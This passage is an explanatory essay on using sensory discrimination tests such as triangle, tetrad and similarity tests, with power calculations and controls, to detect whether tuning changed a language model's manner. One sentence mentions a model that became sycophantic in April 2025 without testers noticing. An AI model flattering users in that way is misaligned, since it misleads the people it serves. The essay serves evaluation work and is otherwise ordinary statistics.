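If the team gets 12 of 24 answers correct, one short of the pass mark, it can't conclude that the tuning had no perceptible effect. Guessing would give 8 correct answers on average. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion of discriminators runs from zero to 56%, so the result is compatible with both no difference and a large one.

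Small tests often miss real differences. If the true proportion of discriminators is 25%, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the team will give fewer than 13 correct answers in 58% of such experiments. A developer who wanted to report "no difference" could make that result more likely by using fewer assessors.

In the vegetable study, Loustau and colleagues found a significant difference in 10 of their 15 tests. With green peas, 21 of 45 people correctly identified the odd sample, which is significant (p = 0.043). With fava beans, 22 of 54 did so, which isn't (p = 0.156). But the bean result is compatible with up to about 29% discriminators, at 95% confidence, which is more than the 20% estimated for the peas. These results therefore don't show that people can taste how peas were grown but not how beans were.

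### The similarity test

A developer who hopes to show that tuning left the model's manner alone needs a test designed for that purpose. ISO points out that nobody can prove two products identical. What a similarity test can show is that any difference is smaller than a chosen limit. It works as follows:

1. The team decides what proportion of discriminators it could tolerate, say 30%, and writes this down before collecting any answers.
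2. It converts the limit into a rate of correct answers. In a triangle test, 30% discriminators would give 1/3 + 0.30 × 2/3, or 53.3% correct.
3. It finds the highest score that would be rare if the true rate were that high. With 60 answers, a score of 25 or fewer has a probability of 4.6%, and 26 or fewer has a probability of 7.7%. The highest passing score at the 5% level is therefore 25.
4. It runs the test and declares the models similar, within the 30% limit, if assessors get no more than 25 right.

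The null hypothesis is now that the difference is at least as large as the limit, so a small or careless experiment no longer favours the developer. With only 24 answers, the models would pass only if at most eight were correct, and two indistinguishable models would fail 41% of the time, compared with 7% for 60 answers. ISO therefore suggests about 60 assessors for a similarity test and 24 to 30 for a difference test.

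An equivalent method is to calculate an upper confidence bound for the proportion of discriminators and check that it is below the limit. Reporting the bound is more informative than reporting only a pass, because readers with a stricter limit can check whether the models meet it too.

The labels for the two errors can cause confusion. ISO uses β for the risk of declaring products similar when they aren't, while ASTM swaps the letters in a similarity test and calls the same risk α. Describing the error in words is safer.

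The limit has to be set before the test because almost any result counts as similarity if the limit is high enough. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch could see an upper bound of 34% and then choose a limit of 35%. Stricter limits require more answers. With both error rates at 5%, a triangle test needs 66 answers for a limit of 30%, 147 for 20% and 572 for 10%, according to a table from a Spanish edition of the standards, reproduced in *A proof of concept on triangular test evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Gonzalez-Corbelle, Alonso and Bugarín, 2020).

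The team has only eight assessors, and ISO does not accept repeated answers from the same person as independent in a similarity test. Eight people reading 60 sets therefore can't replace 60 people reading one each unless the team uses a different analysis.

A similarity test, like an average, can hide a change confined to a few prompts. If every reader could detect the change on three of the 60 prompts and the other 57 stayed the same, the overall proportion of discriminators would be 5%, well under a limit of 20% or 30%. One remedy is to set separate limits for the kinds of prompt that matter most, but each kind then needs enough answers of its own.

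### Two meteorologists and 102 readers

The closest precedent for text is a 2020 study by Gonzalez-Corbelle and colleagues at the University of Santiago de Compostela. They wanted a more objective way to evaluate programs that write text from data, so they adopted the difference and similarity versions of the triangle test. As a trial run, they applied the test only to human writing, using short weather forecasts by two meteorologists at MeteoGalicia, the Galician weather agency.

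Each question showed three pictures of the sky over Galicia, each for one day and with a short description. The same meteorologist had written two of the descriptions, and the reader had to pick the one by a different author. The three descriptions seem to have covered different weather, so readers had to separate an author's style from the content. Someone who saw two sunny days and a wet one might well have picked the wet one. A test of two models can avoid much of this problem by giving both the same prompt.

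The expert readers were four physicists who worked with climate, ocean and weather models and knew the vocabulary. Each answered six questions, for a total of 24. Gonzalez-Corbelle and colleagues intended 24 answers to give a 95% probability of finding a difference if half the judges could perceive one. With a pass mark of 13 correct answers, the exact probability is 93.2%.

The result of the expert test can't be determined, because the paper contradicts itself and doesn't report how many of the 24 answers were correct. It states that "50% of the judges could appreciate difference between the samples", but the next sentence says that the results "denied that 50% of the judges were able to perceive difference". A score below 13 would fit the denial better. A score of 13 or more would show that the experts perceived some difference, but not that half of them did, since 13 correct answers correspond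 to an estimate of only 31%.

The paper's approximate formula for the pass mark can also give a value that is too low. The formula is $n/3 + z\sqrt{2n/9}$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of answers and $z$ is 1.64 at the 5% level. With 24 answers, it gives 11.8, which rounds up to 12, but the correct pass mark is 13, as the table beside the formula shows. A pass mark of 12 has a false alarm rate of 6.8%, above the intended 5%.

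The second test was a similarity test with members of the public, and its results are complete. Ninety-eight people answered one question each, and 36 were right. Guessing alone would produce about 33 correct answers, and would produce 36 or more about 27% of the time. Gonzalez-Corbelle and colleagues set the limit at 30% discriminators and calculated a 99% upper bound with the normal approximation:

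$$1.5 \times \frac{36}{98} - 0.5 + 1.5 \times 2.33 \times \sqrt{\frac{\frac{36}{98}\left(1 - \frac{36}{98}\right)}{98}} = 0.051 + 0.170 = 0.221$$

The best estimate is therefore that 5.1% of readers are discriminators, with an upper bound of 22.1%. The exact binomial calculation gives a slightly higher bound of 23.4%. Both bounds are below 30%, so the conclusion holds for these readers and forecasts.

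It is unclear when the researchers chose the 30% limit. Their table lists 98 judges as the number needed for that limit with error risks of 5% and 1%, and exactly 98 people took part. They may have recruited to that number or picked the settings to match the turnout. They remark that, in practice, the number of judges available will probably determine how sensitive a test can be. The timing makes little difference here, because any limit above 23.4% leads to the same verdict.

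The study shows that people can run a triangle test on texts with little difficulty, and that ordinary readers could rarely, if ever, tell these two forecasters apart. It provides no usable evidence about expert readers. It also doesn't show how sensitive readers would be to preference tuning, which can change answers much more than forecasters' styles differ.

### Tests on machine-written text since 2020

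Gonzalez-Corbelle and colleagues planned to compare machine-written texts with human ones next. No triangle or tetrad test on a language model's output seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work for text is *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a developer recognise text from its own model. To test whether the watermark affected the quality of the answers, the researchers asked readers in five languages to compare watermarked answers with ordinary ones. Readers could prefer one answer or rate both as good or both as bad. When they preferred one, they did not choose either version significantly more often (p = 0.54 with all languages pooled).

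The researchers recognised that this alone didn't show equivalence, so they also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 5%. It has the same logic as a similarity test, except that it measures preference. The researchers treated ties as evidence that readers couldn't perceive the watermark, but a reader who rates two answers as equally good may still notice that one is formal and the other chatty. To find out whether the watermark was imperceptible, the researchers would have needed to ask readers which answers had it, or which of three answers was the odd one out.

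## The size of a difference, and which test finds it with the fewest answers

The share of correct answers in a discrimination test is a poor guide to the size of a difference because it depends on the test as well as the models. The same assessors comparing the same two models might be right 42% of the time in a triangle test and 76% of the time in a directional paired test. To compare formats, or choose the one that needs the least reading, a team needs a measure of the difference that doesn't depend on the test. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which comes from a model of perception that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927.

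### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose that every refusal gives the reader an impression of how much it lectures, with a strength between 0 and 10. The strength varies even when all the refusals come from one model. Some lecture more than others, and the same reader may take a sentence as friendly advice in the morning and as a sermon in the afternoon. Thurstone's model treats all this variation as noise and assumes that the impressions form a bell curve around an average. Each model has its own curve, and d′ is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations:

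$$d' = \frac{\mu_B - \mu_A}{\sigma}$$

If the average is 3 for the baseline model and 5 for the tuned model, and the standard deviation is 2 for both, d′ is 1.

Two curves at that distance overlap a good deal. About 16% of the tuned model's refusals seem less preachy than the baseline's average refusal. A reader who sees one refusal, equally likely to come from either model, can identify its source at most 69% of the time, which corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.38. The maximum accuracy rises to 84% with a d′ of 2 and 93% with a d′ of 3.

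Assessors only make choices and never report these strengths, so the team calculates the d′ that would produce the observed share of correct choices. The conversion varies by test because assessors decide differently in each one.

### From d′ to correct answers

In the directional paired test, the assessor reads one answer from each model and picks the one that seems to lecture more. Put the centre of the baseline's curve at 0 and the centre of the tuned model's at d′, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The choice is correct when the tuned impression minus the baseline impression is above zero. On average this difference equals d′. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent impressions add up. The probability of a correct choice is therefore

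$$P_{\text{directional}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a d′ of 1, this gives Φ(0.71), or 76%.

In the triangle test, the assessor doesn't know what to look for and can only compare how far apart the three impressions are. Call the gap between the two impressions from the same model $u$, and the distance from their midpoint to the third impression $v$. The assessor picks the right answer if the third impression is farther from each of the other two than they are from each other, which happens when $|v|$ is more than 1.5 times $|u|$. The gap $u$ has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √2, while $v$ has an average of d′ (or −d′) and a standard deviation of √1.5. Adding up the probabilities over every possible gap leads to the function that Christensen gives:

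$$P_{\text{triangle}} = 2\int_0^\infty \left\{\Phi\!\left[-z\sqrt{3} + d'\sqrt{2/3}\right] + \Phi\!\left[-z\sqrt{3} - d'\sqrt{2/3}\right]\right\}\varphi(z)\,dz$$

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

In the tetrad test, the assessor sorts four answers into two similar pairs. If the answers differ in only one quality, this means putting the two strongest impressions together and the two weakest together. The result is correct when both impressions from one model are stronger than both from the other. Ennis, Ennis and colleagues (1998), in *Thurstonian models for variants of the method of tetrads*, derived the function for this rule, which computer code by Bi and Kuesten implements as

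$$P_{\text{tetrad}} = 1 - 2\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\left[2\,\Phi(x)\,\Phi(x-d') - \Phi(x-d')^2\right]dx$$

The table shows the results for two sizes of difference. The last column shows the scores for a d′ of 1 after the usual correction for guessing.

| Test | Correct by guessing | Correct at d′ = 0.5 | Correct at d′ = 1 | "Discriminators" at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 33.3% | 35.6% | 41.8% | 13% |
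| Duo-trio | 50.0% | 52.2% | 58.2% | 16% |
| Tetrad | 33.3% | 37.8% | 49.4% | 24% |
| Directional paired | 50.0% | 63.8% | 76.0% | 52% |

Small differences are particularly hard to find with a test that doesn't name an attribute. When d′ falls from 1 to 0.5, the directional test's lead over guessing falls by about half, from 26 to 14 percentage points, while the triangle test's lead falls by almost three quarters, from 8.5 points to 2.3. *sensR*, a free package for the statistical language R, does all of these calculations (Christensen and Brockhoff, 2023).

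### Why the proportion of discriminators depends on the test

The proportion of discriminators is an awkward measure of size because it depends on the test. In the last column of the table it runs from 13% to 52%, although the assessors and the models are the same in every row. The measure is based on what ASTM (2024) calls the "guessing model", which divides assessors into discriminators and guessers. If that division were right, every test would give the same proportion. In Thurstone's model, all assessors perceive the difference through noise, and the proportion varies because some tasks make better use of noisy impressions than others.

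In a similarity test that uses the triangle format, a limit of 20% discriminators is looser than it sounds. It corresponds to a d′ of 1.29, according to Christensen. At that size, assessors told to look for lecturing would pick the preachier model 82% of the time. A developer could therefore declare two models similar after a triangle test even though users who care about lecturing would easily tell them apart. Setting the limit in d′ or stating the test format alongside the percentage avoids this problem.

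The advantage of d′ is that different tests should give the same value, apart from sampling error. *Thurstonian Scaling for Sensory Discrimination Methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2024) illustrates this with 100 tests in each of several formats. A d′ of about 1 corresponds to 42 correct answers in the triangle test, 49 in the tetrad test and 76 in the directional paired test. But the standard error is 0.31 for the triangle test, 0.18 for the tetrad test and 0.19 for the directional test, so the triangle format needs about three times as many tests to measure a difference of this size equally precisely.

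A d′ from a triangle or tetrad test also doesn't show the direction of a difference. If two tuned models each have a d′ of 1 from the baseline, one may lecture more than the baseline and the other less. The team has to compare the two tuned models with each other to find out how different they are.

### The discriminating non-discriminators

Food researchers found that people who could not reliably pick the odd sample out of three did much better when asked for the strongest or weakest of the three. The chance of guessing correctly is one in three in both tasks, so people seemed both able and unable to tell the samples apart. Schifferstein (2022) recounts in *Jan E.R. Frijters (1947–2022)* that the Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters explained this "paradox of discriminatory nondiscriminators" by the difference between the tasks.

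Suppose an assessor reads three refusals and forms an impression of how much each one lectures. The two baseline refusals come across as a 3 and a 5, and the tuned refusal as a 6. The assessor will correctly pick the 6 if asked which refusal lectures most, but will wrongly pick the 3 if asked for the odd one out, because the 5 and the 6 are closest together. In Thurstone's model with a d′ of 1, assessors are right 63% of the time when they look for the strongest of three and 42% of the time when they look for the odd one out.

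Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested this explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They smelled paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a fragrance chemical, at seven concentrations. Each set of three strips compared the middle concentration with one of the other six. Participants first looked for the odd strip in each set. They then went through the sets again for the strongest and for the weakest strip; one group looked for the strongest first and the other for the weakest first.

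When the difference in concentration was largest, the two groups found the odd strip 54% and 57% of the time, but participants identified the strongest strip 80% of the time and the weakest 91% of the time. At one of the smallest differences, the groups found the odd strip 35% and 37% of the time, barely better than guessing, but participants identified the strongest strip 43% of the time and the weakest 54% of the time.

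Frijters converted each score into a distance with the formula for its task and measured how quickly the distance grew with concentration. The slope averaged 3.90 when people looked for the odd strip and 3.56 when they looked for the strongest or weakest, which is not a significant difference. With only 18 people, this doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, and practice may have helped with the later tasks because the search for the odd strip always came first. But the 9% gap between the slopes is small compared with the gap of more than 20 points between the raw scores, so the results fit the explanation well.

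Frijters also suggested that the triangle test ask which two samples are most similar, instead of "Which is the odd one?" Assessors often report that all three samples seem different, which makes the original question confusing. The advice suits model answers even better than smells, because two answers from the same model nearly always differ in wording.

The same confusion led some researchers to conclude that liking was the more sensitive measure, because people in older experiments gave more consistent answers when choosing by preference than when picking the odd sample. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can…* attributes the gap to the tasks' different decision rules. When the preference task had the same structure as the oddity task, people did no better at it. A developer who finds that preference votes separate two models more clearly than a triangle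 test does should not conclude that readers' preferences are more sensitive than their perception.

### Power with 24 tests

The formulas make it possible to calculate what the invented team can expect from its eight assessors if each completes three tests. The steps for a triangle test and a d′ of 1 are:

1. Take the pass mark, which is 13 correct answers out of 24.
2. Convert d′ into a probability of being correct, which is 41.8%.
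3. Calculate how often someone with that probability reaches the pass mark. The answer is 15%.

The team would therefore miss a difference of this size in 85 of 100 experiments. The next table repeats the calculation for the other formats. It also compares all the formats for the same number of texts read, since a tetrad test requires four texts and a directional test only two. The 24 triangle tests use 72 texts, enough for 18 tetrad tests or 36 directional ones.

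| Test | Pass mark in 24 tests | Power with 24 tests | Tests from 72 texts | Power with 72 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 13 | 15% | 24 | 15% |
| Duo-trio | 17 | 15% | 24 | 15% |
| Tetrad | 13 | 40% | 18 | 39% |
| Directional paired | 17 | 80% | 36 | 93% |

The directional figures assume a written prediction. Without one, the pass mark is 18 and the power with 24 tests falls to 65%. All the figures assume that the tests are independent, and the actual false alarm rates vary between 2.8% and 4.3% because scores are whole numbers. Neither the independence assumption nor the variation in false alarm rates comes close to explaining the gap between 15% and 80%.

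Recruiting more people is an inefficient way to close that gap. With 16 assessors and 48 triangle tests, the power would still be only about 33%. Reaching 80% would take roughly 200 triangle tests, or 67 assessors doing three each, while eight assessors can reach it once they know what to look for. For a slightly smaller d′ of 0.9, Christensen calculates that a triangle test needs 297 responses for 80% power, compared with 28 for a directional test.

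Christensen also warns that adding tests can lower the power. With 300 triangle tests instead of 297, the power drops from 80.2% to 77.4%, because the pass mark rises by one and the false alarm rate falls. A team should calculate the power for the exact number of tests it plans, rather than round up to a convenient number.

### The price of naming an attribute

A directional test detects only changes in the quality that assessors are told to compare. If the tuning only made the answers warmer, assessors comparing how much the answers lecture will split about evenly, however obvious the warmth is. Even a very powerful test of politeness would not have helped OpenAI's testers in April 2025, when the model had become sycophantic.

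One remedy is to name several attributes, but each extra question adds another chance of a false alarm. If the team runs 24 directional tests on each of five attributes, with a pass mark of 17, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15% when nothing has changed. Raising the pass mark to 19 brings that chance below 2% but cuts the power for each attribute from 80% to 47%. With three attributes, a pass mark of 18 is enough, and the power is 65%. Even with five attributes, this approach is more likely to find the change than one triangle test, provided that the change is among them, but it requires reading 240 texts instead of 72.

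A directional test can miss a change in the attribute it names. In the earlier warmth example, the average stayed the same while the spread tripled, so assessors who compare the warmth of two answers will pick each model half the time. The triangle test does better. If both curves are bell-shaped with the same centre and one is three times as wide, assessors will be right about 42% of the time, the same as for a d′ of 1 with equal spreads.

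That average combines two very different success rates. Assessors are right 62% of the time when the odd answer comes from the more variable model, because it is often far from the other two, but only 22% of the time when it comes from the steadier model, because it tends to fall between the others. A team that always used a tuned answer as the odd one would get a flattering score, so the balanced orders are needed to control for this difference as well as for position effects.

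When a developer has a specific worry, a directional test needs by far the fewest answers to check it. A test without a named attribute needs more, but the extra answers are worth collecting to check for unexpected changes. The tetrad is the natural choice for that if assessors can cope with four texts.

### Does a fourth sample cancel the tetrad's advantage?

The tetrad's higher power assumes that a fourth sample doesn't make the others harder to judge. New Food's *Comparison of sensory methods* suggests that it might, especially with strongly flavoured foods, because of taste fatigue or fading memory of the first sample. In Thurstone's model, either effect adds noise, which lowers d′ for the same products.

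Guessing gives the same score in both tests, so the tetrad keeps its advantage as long as its percentage correct is higher than the triangle's. The common rule is that d′ can fall by up to a third, which corresponds to 50% more noise. The formulas give a slightly stricter limit for small differences. When d′ is 1 in the triangle test, the two tests break even if it falls to 0.70 in the tetrad, or about 42% more noise.

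Comparisons in sensory science have so far stayed within the limit:

- Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul (2012), in *A large-scale experimental comparison of the tetrad and triangle tests in children*, compared the two tests on a large scale with children, who might be expected to struggle with a fourth sample. The measured difference did shrink, but the tetrad remained more powerful.
- Brewing chemists compared the tests on beers with small differences and found a d′ 15% lower with the tetrad. Applied to a d′ of 1, a loss of that size would reduce the tetrad's power over 24 tests from 40% to 25%, still above the triangle's 15%. The brewers' tasters were also right more often with the tetrad, though not significantly so.
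- Carlisle (2014), in *Comparison of Triangle and Tetrad Discrimination Methodology in Applied, Industrial Manner*, found a larger difference with the triangle in a few cases, but panellists rated the two tests as about equally difficult.

Extra samples may even make a test more sensitive. *Reconsidering the Specified Tetrad Test* (Garcia, Ennis and Prinyawiwatkul, 2013) compared the directional paired test, which uses two samples, with a version of the tetrad in which assessors know the attribute and pick the two stronger of four samples. The tetrad was significantly more sensitive, although Ennis and Jesionka had earlier argued that its small theoretical gain couldn't justify two more samples. Garcia and colleagues called for further research before anyone relied on the result.

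It is unclear how far any of this applies to text. Reading leaves no aftertaste, and assessors can reread an answer as often as they like, so two of the main problems with a fourth food sample disappear. Memory is probably a bigger problem, because three texts make three pairs to compare and four make six. That is manageable for 50-word refusals, but with 500-word answers the assessor has to remember 2,000 words or keep rereading. ASTM's tetrad standard also includes a caution about products for which four samples are a burden, and long answers may well belong in that category.

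The team could run both tests on the same two models and compare the d′ values, but this would take several hundred tests of each kind. From Bi and Kuesten's figures, with 100 tests of each kind, the difference between the two values would have a standard error of 0.36, which is larger than the drop of 0.30 that would cancel the tetrad's advantage. For a panel of eight, it makes more sense to reserve the tetrad for short answers.

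Assessors may also misunderstand the task. Suppose four answers give impressions of 1, 4, 5 and 8. Sorting them into two similar pairs puts 1 with 4 and 5 with 8. Someone who instead looks for the two most similar answers will pick 4 and 5, leaving 1 and 8 as the other pair. *How task instructions affect performance on the unspecified tetrad test* examined this risk with 1,857 untrained people and colour swatches arranged this way, so that only those who sorted all four would answer correctly. A text panel could include a few sets built this way in its practice round.

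### Answers that differ in many ways at once

Real answers differ in more than the single quality considered so far. They also differ in qualities such as length, examples, vocabulary and the order of points, and most of these differences have nothing to do with the tuning. In the model that Greengard and colleagues use, each impression is a point in a space with one dimension for each quality, and the assessor picks the point farthest from the other two. Qualities that the tuning didn't change still add distance between the points, which makes the changed quality harder to notice.

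If only one quality varies and its d′ is 1, their equation gives 41.8% correct answers in a triangle test. Adding a second, irrelevant quality with the same amount of noise reduces this to 40.2%, and adding nine reduces it to about 37%. With nine, the power of 24 tests is between 6% and 7%, little better than the false alarm rate of 2.8%. Two answers from the same model can easily differ in ten qualities, so triangle tests are probably weaker for text than experience with food suggests, although nobody appears to have measured by how much.

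An assessor who knows how noisy the qualities are, but not where either source's average lies, can't exceed the 37% by paying closer attention. Greengard and colleagues prove that comparing distances in this way, after allowing for the noise in each quality, is the best possible strategy for such an assessor. To do better, the assessor needs some idea of what changed, which a named attribute provides. In a directional test, assessors who can ignore the other nine qualities are still right 76% of the time. It is unclear whether readers can judge lecturing without being influenced by length or warmth, and they may need training to do so.

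Tuning can also change several qualities together, which makes the overall difference larger. If the qualities vary independently, the overall d′ is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so three shifts of 0.6 give an overall d′ of 1.04. A triangle test measures this combined difference, while a directional test on one attribute measures only that attribute's shift of 0.6. Even so, 24 directional tests would detect the single shift 41% of the time, while the triangle test would detect the combined difference less than 20% of the time.

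Until recently, estimating such models from data was slow. Greengard and colleagues cut the time for one analysis, of 6,000 triangle tests on colour by a single participant, from 44 minutes to 0.3 seconds. Their fast method for the triangle test handles two or three dimensions, and they note that the same mathematics applies to the tetrad. Three dimensions are enough for colour, but nobody knows how many dimensions readers use when they compare two answers. A team can reduce the number through its choice of prompts. If it uses twenty requests for the same kind of forbidden help, the refusals will have much the same content, so the manner of refusing will account for more of the difference between them. A change in tone is much easier to miss in answers to twenty open-ended requests for personal advice, because each model can say something new every time.

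## Separating the effect of tuning from ordinary variation

The main obstacle to using food tests on language models is that one model's answers to the same prompt vary so much. Most of the noise in a taste test comes from the taster, but in a reading test the samples add noise too, so the team has to separate the effect of the tuning from differences that would exist without it.

Variation among a model's responses can make a difference between models much harder to detect. In the earlier lecturing example, the two models' averages were two points apart and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so d′, the difference in standard deviations of noise, was 1. Suppose the reader alone accounts for a standard deviation of 1 and variation among the refusals accounts for the rest. If each model always repeated one refusal, at its average level of lecturing, only the reader's noise would remain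 and d′ would be 2. Assessors would then be right in 60% of triangle tests instead of 42%, and 24 tests would detect the difference 80% of the time instead of 15%.

A triangle test on text measures whether the difference between two models is large compared with the ordinary variation among one model's answers. This is the right comparison for detecting a behavioural shift, but panellists have to read more samples than they would have to taste in a triangle test on food.

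### Drawing fresh answers

The guessing rate of one in three holds only if the answers are fresh and the two models wrote them under the same conditions. The team can ensure this as follows:

1. It gives both models the same prompt, standing instructions, length limit and randomness setting, and uses the values that apply to real users. With the randomness turned off, a model returns much the same text every time. As Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out, that checks only the models' most likely output, while users often receive something else.
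2. It starts a new conversation for every answer, so that no answer depends on an earlier one.
3. It generates both models' answers in the same session and alternates between them.
4. It keeps every answer, including the strange ones. If a technical fault cuts an answer off, the team replaces it under a written rule that applies to both models.
5. It uses each answer in one set only.

Generating answers costs very little compared with the assessors' time, so there is no good reason to reuse them.

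### The identical-model control

In an identical-model control, both batches of answers come from the same model, but the assessors aren't told. The team runs the baseline model twice, treats the second batch exactly as it treats the tuned model's answers, and mixes the resulting test sets in with the real ones. Assessors should be right a third of the time on these sets. A clearly higher score suggests that something other than the model is revealing which batch an answer came from. For example, the second batch might have gone through a newer version of the clean-up script and kept its double line breaks.

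The second batch has to go through all the same steps as the tuned model's answers. If the team takes three answers from a single batch and labels one of them odd, it can't detect differences between batches that would give away the odd answer.

A small control can easily miss a problem. If a stray line break let assessors identify the odd answer in a quarter of the sets and they guessed in the others, they would be right half the time, but 24 control tests would still miss the problem 58% of the time. The team should therefore combine the control results from every round. It also shouldn't require the real score to be significantly higher than the control score. If assessors get 13 of 24 real sets right and 8 of 24 control sets, the difference has a p-value of 12%, even though 13 of 24 is significantly above the known chance rate of one third.

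Food companies have a harder time with such controls because their supposedly identical products often differ. In 18 tetrad tests of such products, the median d′ was 0.61, which corresponds to about 40% correct answers instead of the 33% expected from guessing. If the products had been the same, about half of the tests would have come out at or below the guessing rate, and the median d′ would have been close to zero. A frozen model with the same settings, however, has the same distribution of answers every day, so its true d′ against itself is zero.

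The control matters most for tests without a known chance rate. Nobody can know in advance how often assessors will call two answers from one model "different" or prefer one of them. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) reports that relatively few consumers choose "no preference" even when the two samples are supposedly identical. Many preferences between baseline and tuned answers are therefore very little evidence that tuning changed the model until the team knows how many preferences the panel expresses between two baseline answers.

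*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports such a control on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. Researchers submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the site that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the scores were consistent with identical models, but a developer who looked only at the ranking would have seen an improvement of five places.

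Automated tests can repeat the control many times. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) compared each of ten versions of Llama 3 with itself 24 times, using answers generated from different random seeds. Nine versions never set off a false alarm, and the tenth did so 8% of the time. A panel of eight can't read enough to measure its own false alarm rate this precisely, so it has to rely mainly on careful randomisation.

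### The degree-of-difference test

Some foods also vary from sample to sample. A frozen pizza, for example, has a dozen components and differs from batch to batch. In 1985, food scientists introduced a test for such products, the degree-of-difference test, in which assessors rate how different two samples are.

*Degree of difference testing* (Pecore, Stoer and colleagues, 2006) describes and then improves the standard version of the test, in which one batch of the ordinary product serves as the reference. Assessors compare the reference with the new product, a second ordinary batch and itself. The new product counts as different if its difference ratings exceed those of the second ordinary batch.

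The weakness is that the result depends on which batch is the reference. Suppose the reference batch has a sweetness of 4, the second ordinary batch 6 and the new product 2. The new product is less sweet than either ordinary batch, but it is two points from the reference, as is the second batch, so the test detects no difference. Pecore and colleagues therefore compare the new product with both ordinary batches. It is two points from one and four from the other, an average of three, while the ordinary batches are two points apart. They also drop the comparison of the reference with itself, which reflects only slight variation within servings and in how people use the scale.

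With model answers, every text is in effect its own batch. Comparing a text with itself would be pointless, because readers would notice at once. The team instead needs three kinds of pair, all answering the same prompt: two baseline answers (AA), two tuned answers (BB), and one of each (AB). Assessors rate each pair from 0, "no difference", to 10. The result is the average rating of the mixed pairs minus the average for the matched ones:

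$$D = \overline{AB} - \frac{\overline{AA} + \overline{BB}}{2}$$

The earlier warmth example shows why the formula includes the tuned pairs. The baseline model's answers scored 4, 5 and 6 equally often, and the tuned model's scored 2, 5 and 8. If assessors' ratings match the gap in warmth, the average is 0.9 for two baseline answers, 2.7 for two tuned answers and 2.2 for a mixed pair. D is therefore 0.4, so the test detects the change even though average warmth stays at 5. If tuning had instead narrowed the scores from 2, 5 and 8 to 4, 5 and 6, mixed pairs would still average 2.2, but baseline pairs would average 2.7. A team that compared only those two averages would find the mixed pairs more alike than the baseline pairs and miss the change.

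To judge whether D is larger than chance would produce, the team can use a permutation test. It draws two answers from each model for each of its 20 refusal prompts. Each prompt's four answers make six pairs (one AA, one BB and four AB), which gives 120 pairs, or 15 for each assessor. If the tuning changed nothing, the labels A and B are arbitrary, and the three ways of splitting a prompt's four answers into two groups of two are equally likely. The team reshuffles the labels within each prompt thousands of times, recalculates D each time, and counts how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. Gao and colleagues use the same logic in an automated test, with a computed measure of similarity instead of ratings.

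Ennis and Christensen (2014), in *A Thurstonian comparison of the Tetrad and Degree of Difference tests*, calculate that the tetrad is more powerful and more precise than the degree-of-difference test for differences of the size that usually matters to consumers. With long answers, the tetrad could lose that advantage, because assessors have to keep four texts in mind instead of two, which could add noise to their judgements.

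### When 24 answers are worth three

Suppose two models are identical and all eight assessors read the same three texts. One text happens to include an anecdote about a dog, so all eight reasonably mark it as the odd one out. Whether they are right depends only on which text the team recorded as odd, so there is a one in three chance that all eight are right and a two in three chance that all eight are wrong.

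If the team does this with three sets of texts, it collects 24 answers, but the eight answers for each set must be either all right or all wrong.

| Sets the panel gets right | Correct answers out of 24 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.6% |
| 1 | 8 | 44.4% |
| 2 | 16 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 24 | 3.7% |

The 24 answers give only as much information as three independent answers. The panel reaches the usual pass mark of 13 whenever it gets at least two sets right, which raises the false alarm rate from 2.8% to 26%.

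Real assessors wouldn't agree so completely, but even partial agreement reduces the information their answers provide. If the correlation between two assessors' results on the same set is 0.2, eight readings of one set provide as much information as 3.3 independent ones, and the 24 answers provide as much as ten independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to give every assessor new texts. Assessors can share a prompt if the model generates a new answer for each one. If the team has already used shared texts, it can still count each set as one result, with the panel's most common choice as the answer. With three sets, the result would then be significant only if the panel was right on all three.

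### Several answers from one assessor

The team's 24 answers come from eight assessors who each complete three tests. Sensory scientists have disagreed about whether this matters. Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony (2007) argue in *Sensory difference tests* that it does, because people differ in sensitivity, which adds variance that the usual binomial calculation ignores and so produces false alarms.

Kunert and Meyners (1999), in *On the Triangle Test with Replications*, reach the opposite conclusion for the triangle test. They agree that assessors differ when there is a difference to perceive. But if the products are identical, every assessor, however sensitive, has a one-in-three chance of being right. With proper randomisation, all the answers are then independent, even when one person gives many of them, so the ordinary pass mark holds.

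Kunert and Meyners have the better argument about difference tests, because a false alarm can by definition happen only when there is no difference. Their proof requires proper randomisation, which a team that reuses texts no longer has. Variation between assessors still matters for analyses that assume a real difference, such as estimating its size or showing that it is below a limit.

The usual way to allow for this variation is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that each assessor has a personal probability of being correct and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. In the sensR software, *Beta-binomial and chance-corrected beta-binomial models for over-dispersed binomial data* describes the distribution by its mean μ and a number γ between 0 and 1. When γ is near 0, all assessors are about equally good, and when it is near 1,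 some are nearly always right and the others nearly always wrong.

γ is also the correlation between two answers from the same assessor. If an assessor gives $k$ answers, each has a variance of μ(1 − μ), and each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of answers adds a covariance of γμ(1 − μ). The variance of the number correct is therefore

$$k\mu(1-\mu)\left[1 + (k-1)\gamma\right]$$

The repetition inflates the variance by the factor in brackets. Dividing the number of answers by this factor gives the number of different people who would provide the same information with one answer each. The table gives the results for eight assessors.

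| Tests per assessor | Total answers | Worth, if γ = 0.1 | Worth, if γ = 0.2 | Worth, if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
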